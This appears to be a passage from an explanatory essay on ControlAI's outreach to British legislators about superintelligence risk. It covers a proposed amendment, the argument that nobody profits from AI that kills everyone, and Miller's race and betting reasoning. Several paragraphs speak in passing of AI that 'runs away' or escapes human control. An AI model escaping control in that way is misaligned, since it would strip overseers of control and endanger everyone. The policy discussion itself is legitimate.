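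British legislators have gone further in their proposals. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, sponsored by 11 members of three parties, that would require a minister to report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluation appeared. Britain has less to lose than the United States from restraining superintelligence, because British companies lead less of the work.

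### ControlAI's claim about national interest

ControlAI argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, had earlier compared AI with the atomic bomb in a remark quoted in *Elites and AI*. If Germany had built the bomb first and conquered the world, she said, somebody would have profited, but if AI "runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits". She thought this gave people a strong incentive to solve the problem together.

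The claim is strongest when the disaster is nearly certain. It could then help even if every government already privately agreed with it, because governments that fear the technology still need to know that their rivals do too. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) explains that ControlAI asks legislators to sign a public statement because it wants to build this kind of common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the danger and knows that the others know. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

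The word "could" is a problem when disaster is less certain, because many technologies could do terrible harm but probably won't, and a government may have an interest in taking that risk. A government or company may also fully agree that nobody should build AI that would escape control, but believe that its own engineers are building something else. Amodei, for example, could accept ControlAI's sentence without changing his plans.

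The economist James Miller, quoted in *Elites and AI*, argued that the first country to build an obedient superhuman AI could immediately shut down its rivals' projects. He thought this could put two countries in a prisoner's dilemma even if both understood that haste could destroy the world. Salamon is right that nobody profits from the disaster, but governments decide whether to build before they know whether the result will be a disaster or an advantage over their rivals.

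Miller thought that the danger could even attract private investors. He imagined a racehorse called Recursive Darkness, whose defeat would end the world. Suppose the horse has a 10 percent chance of winning and pays five times the stake. A 100-dollar bet would return only 50 dollars on average, so a sensible person would normally keep her money. But if this horse loses, the money she kept will be worthless. If it wins, she will have 500 dollars if she bet and 100 if she did not, so she should bet everything.

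The same reasoning could lead an investor who expects doom to buy shares in the company most likely to cause it. This reasoning depends on the race going ahead whatever she does, which is roughly true of one small investor. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, though *Elites and AI* does not record his reasons. The example fits a large government badly, because a large government can influence the race. The United States, for instance, could stop many of the leading companies from training larger models.
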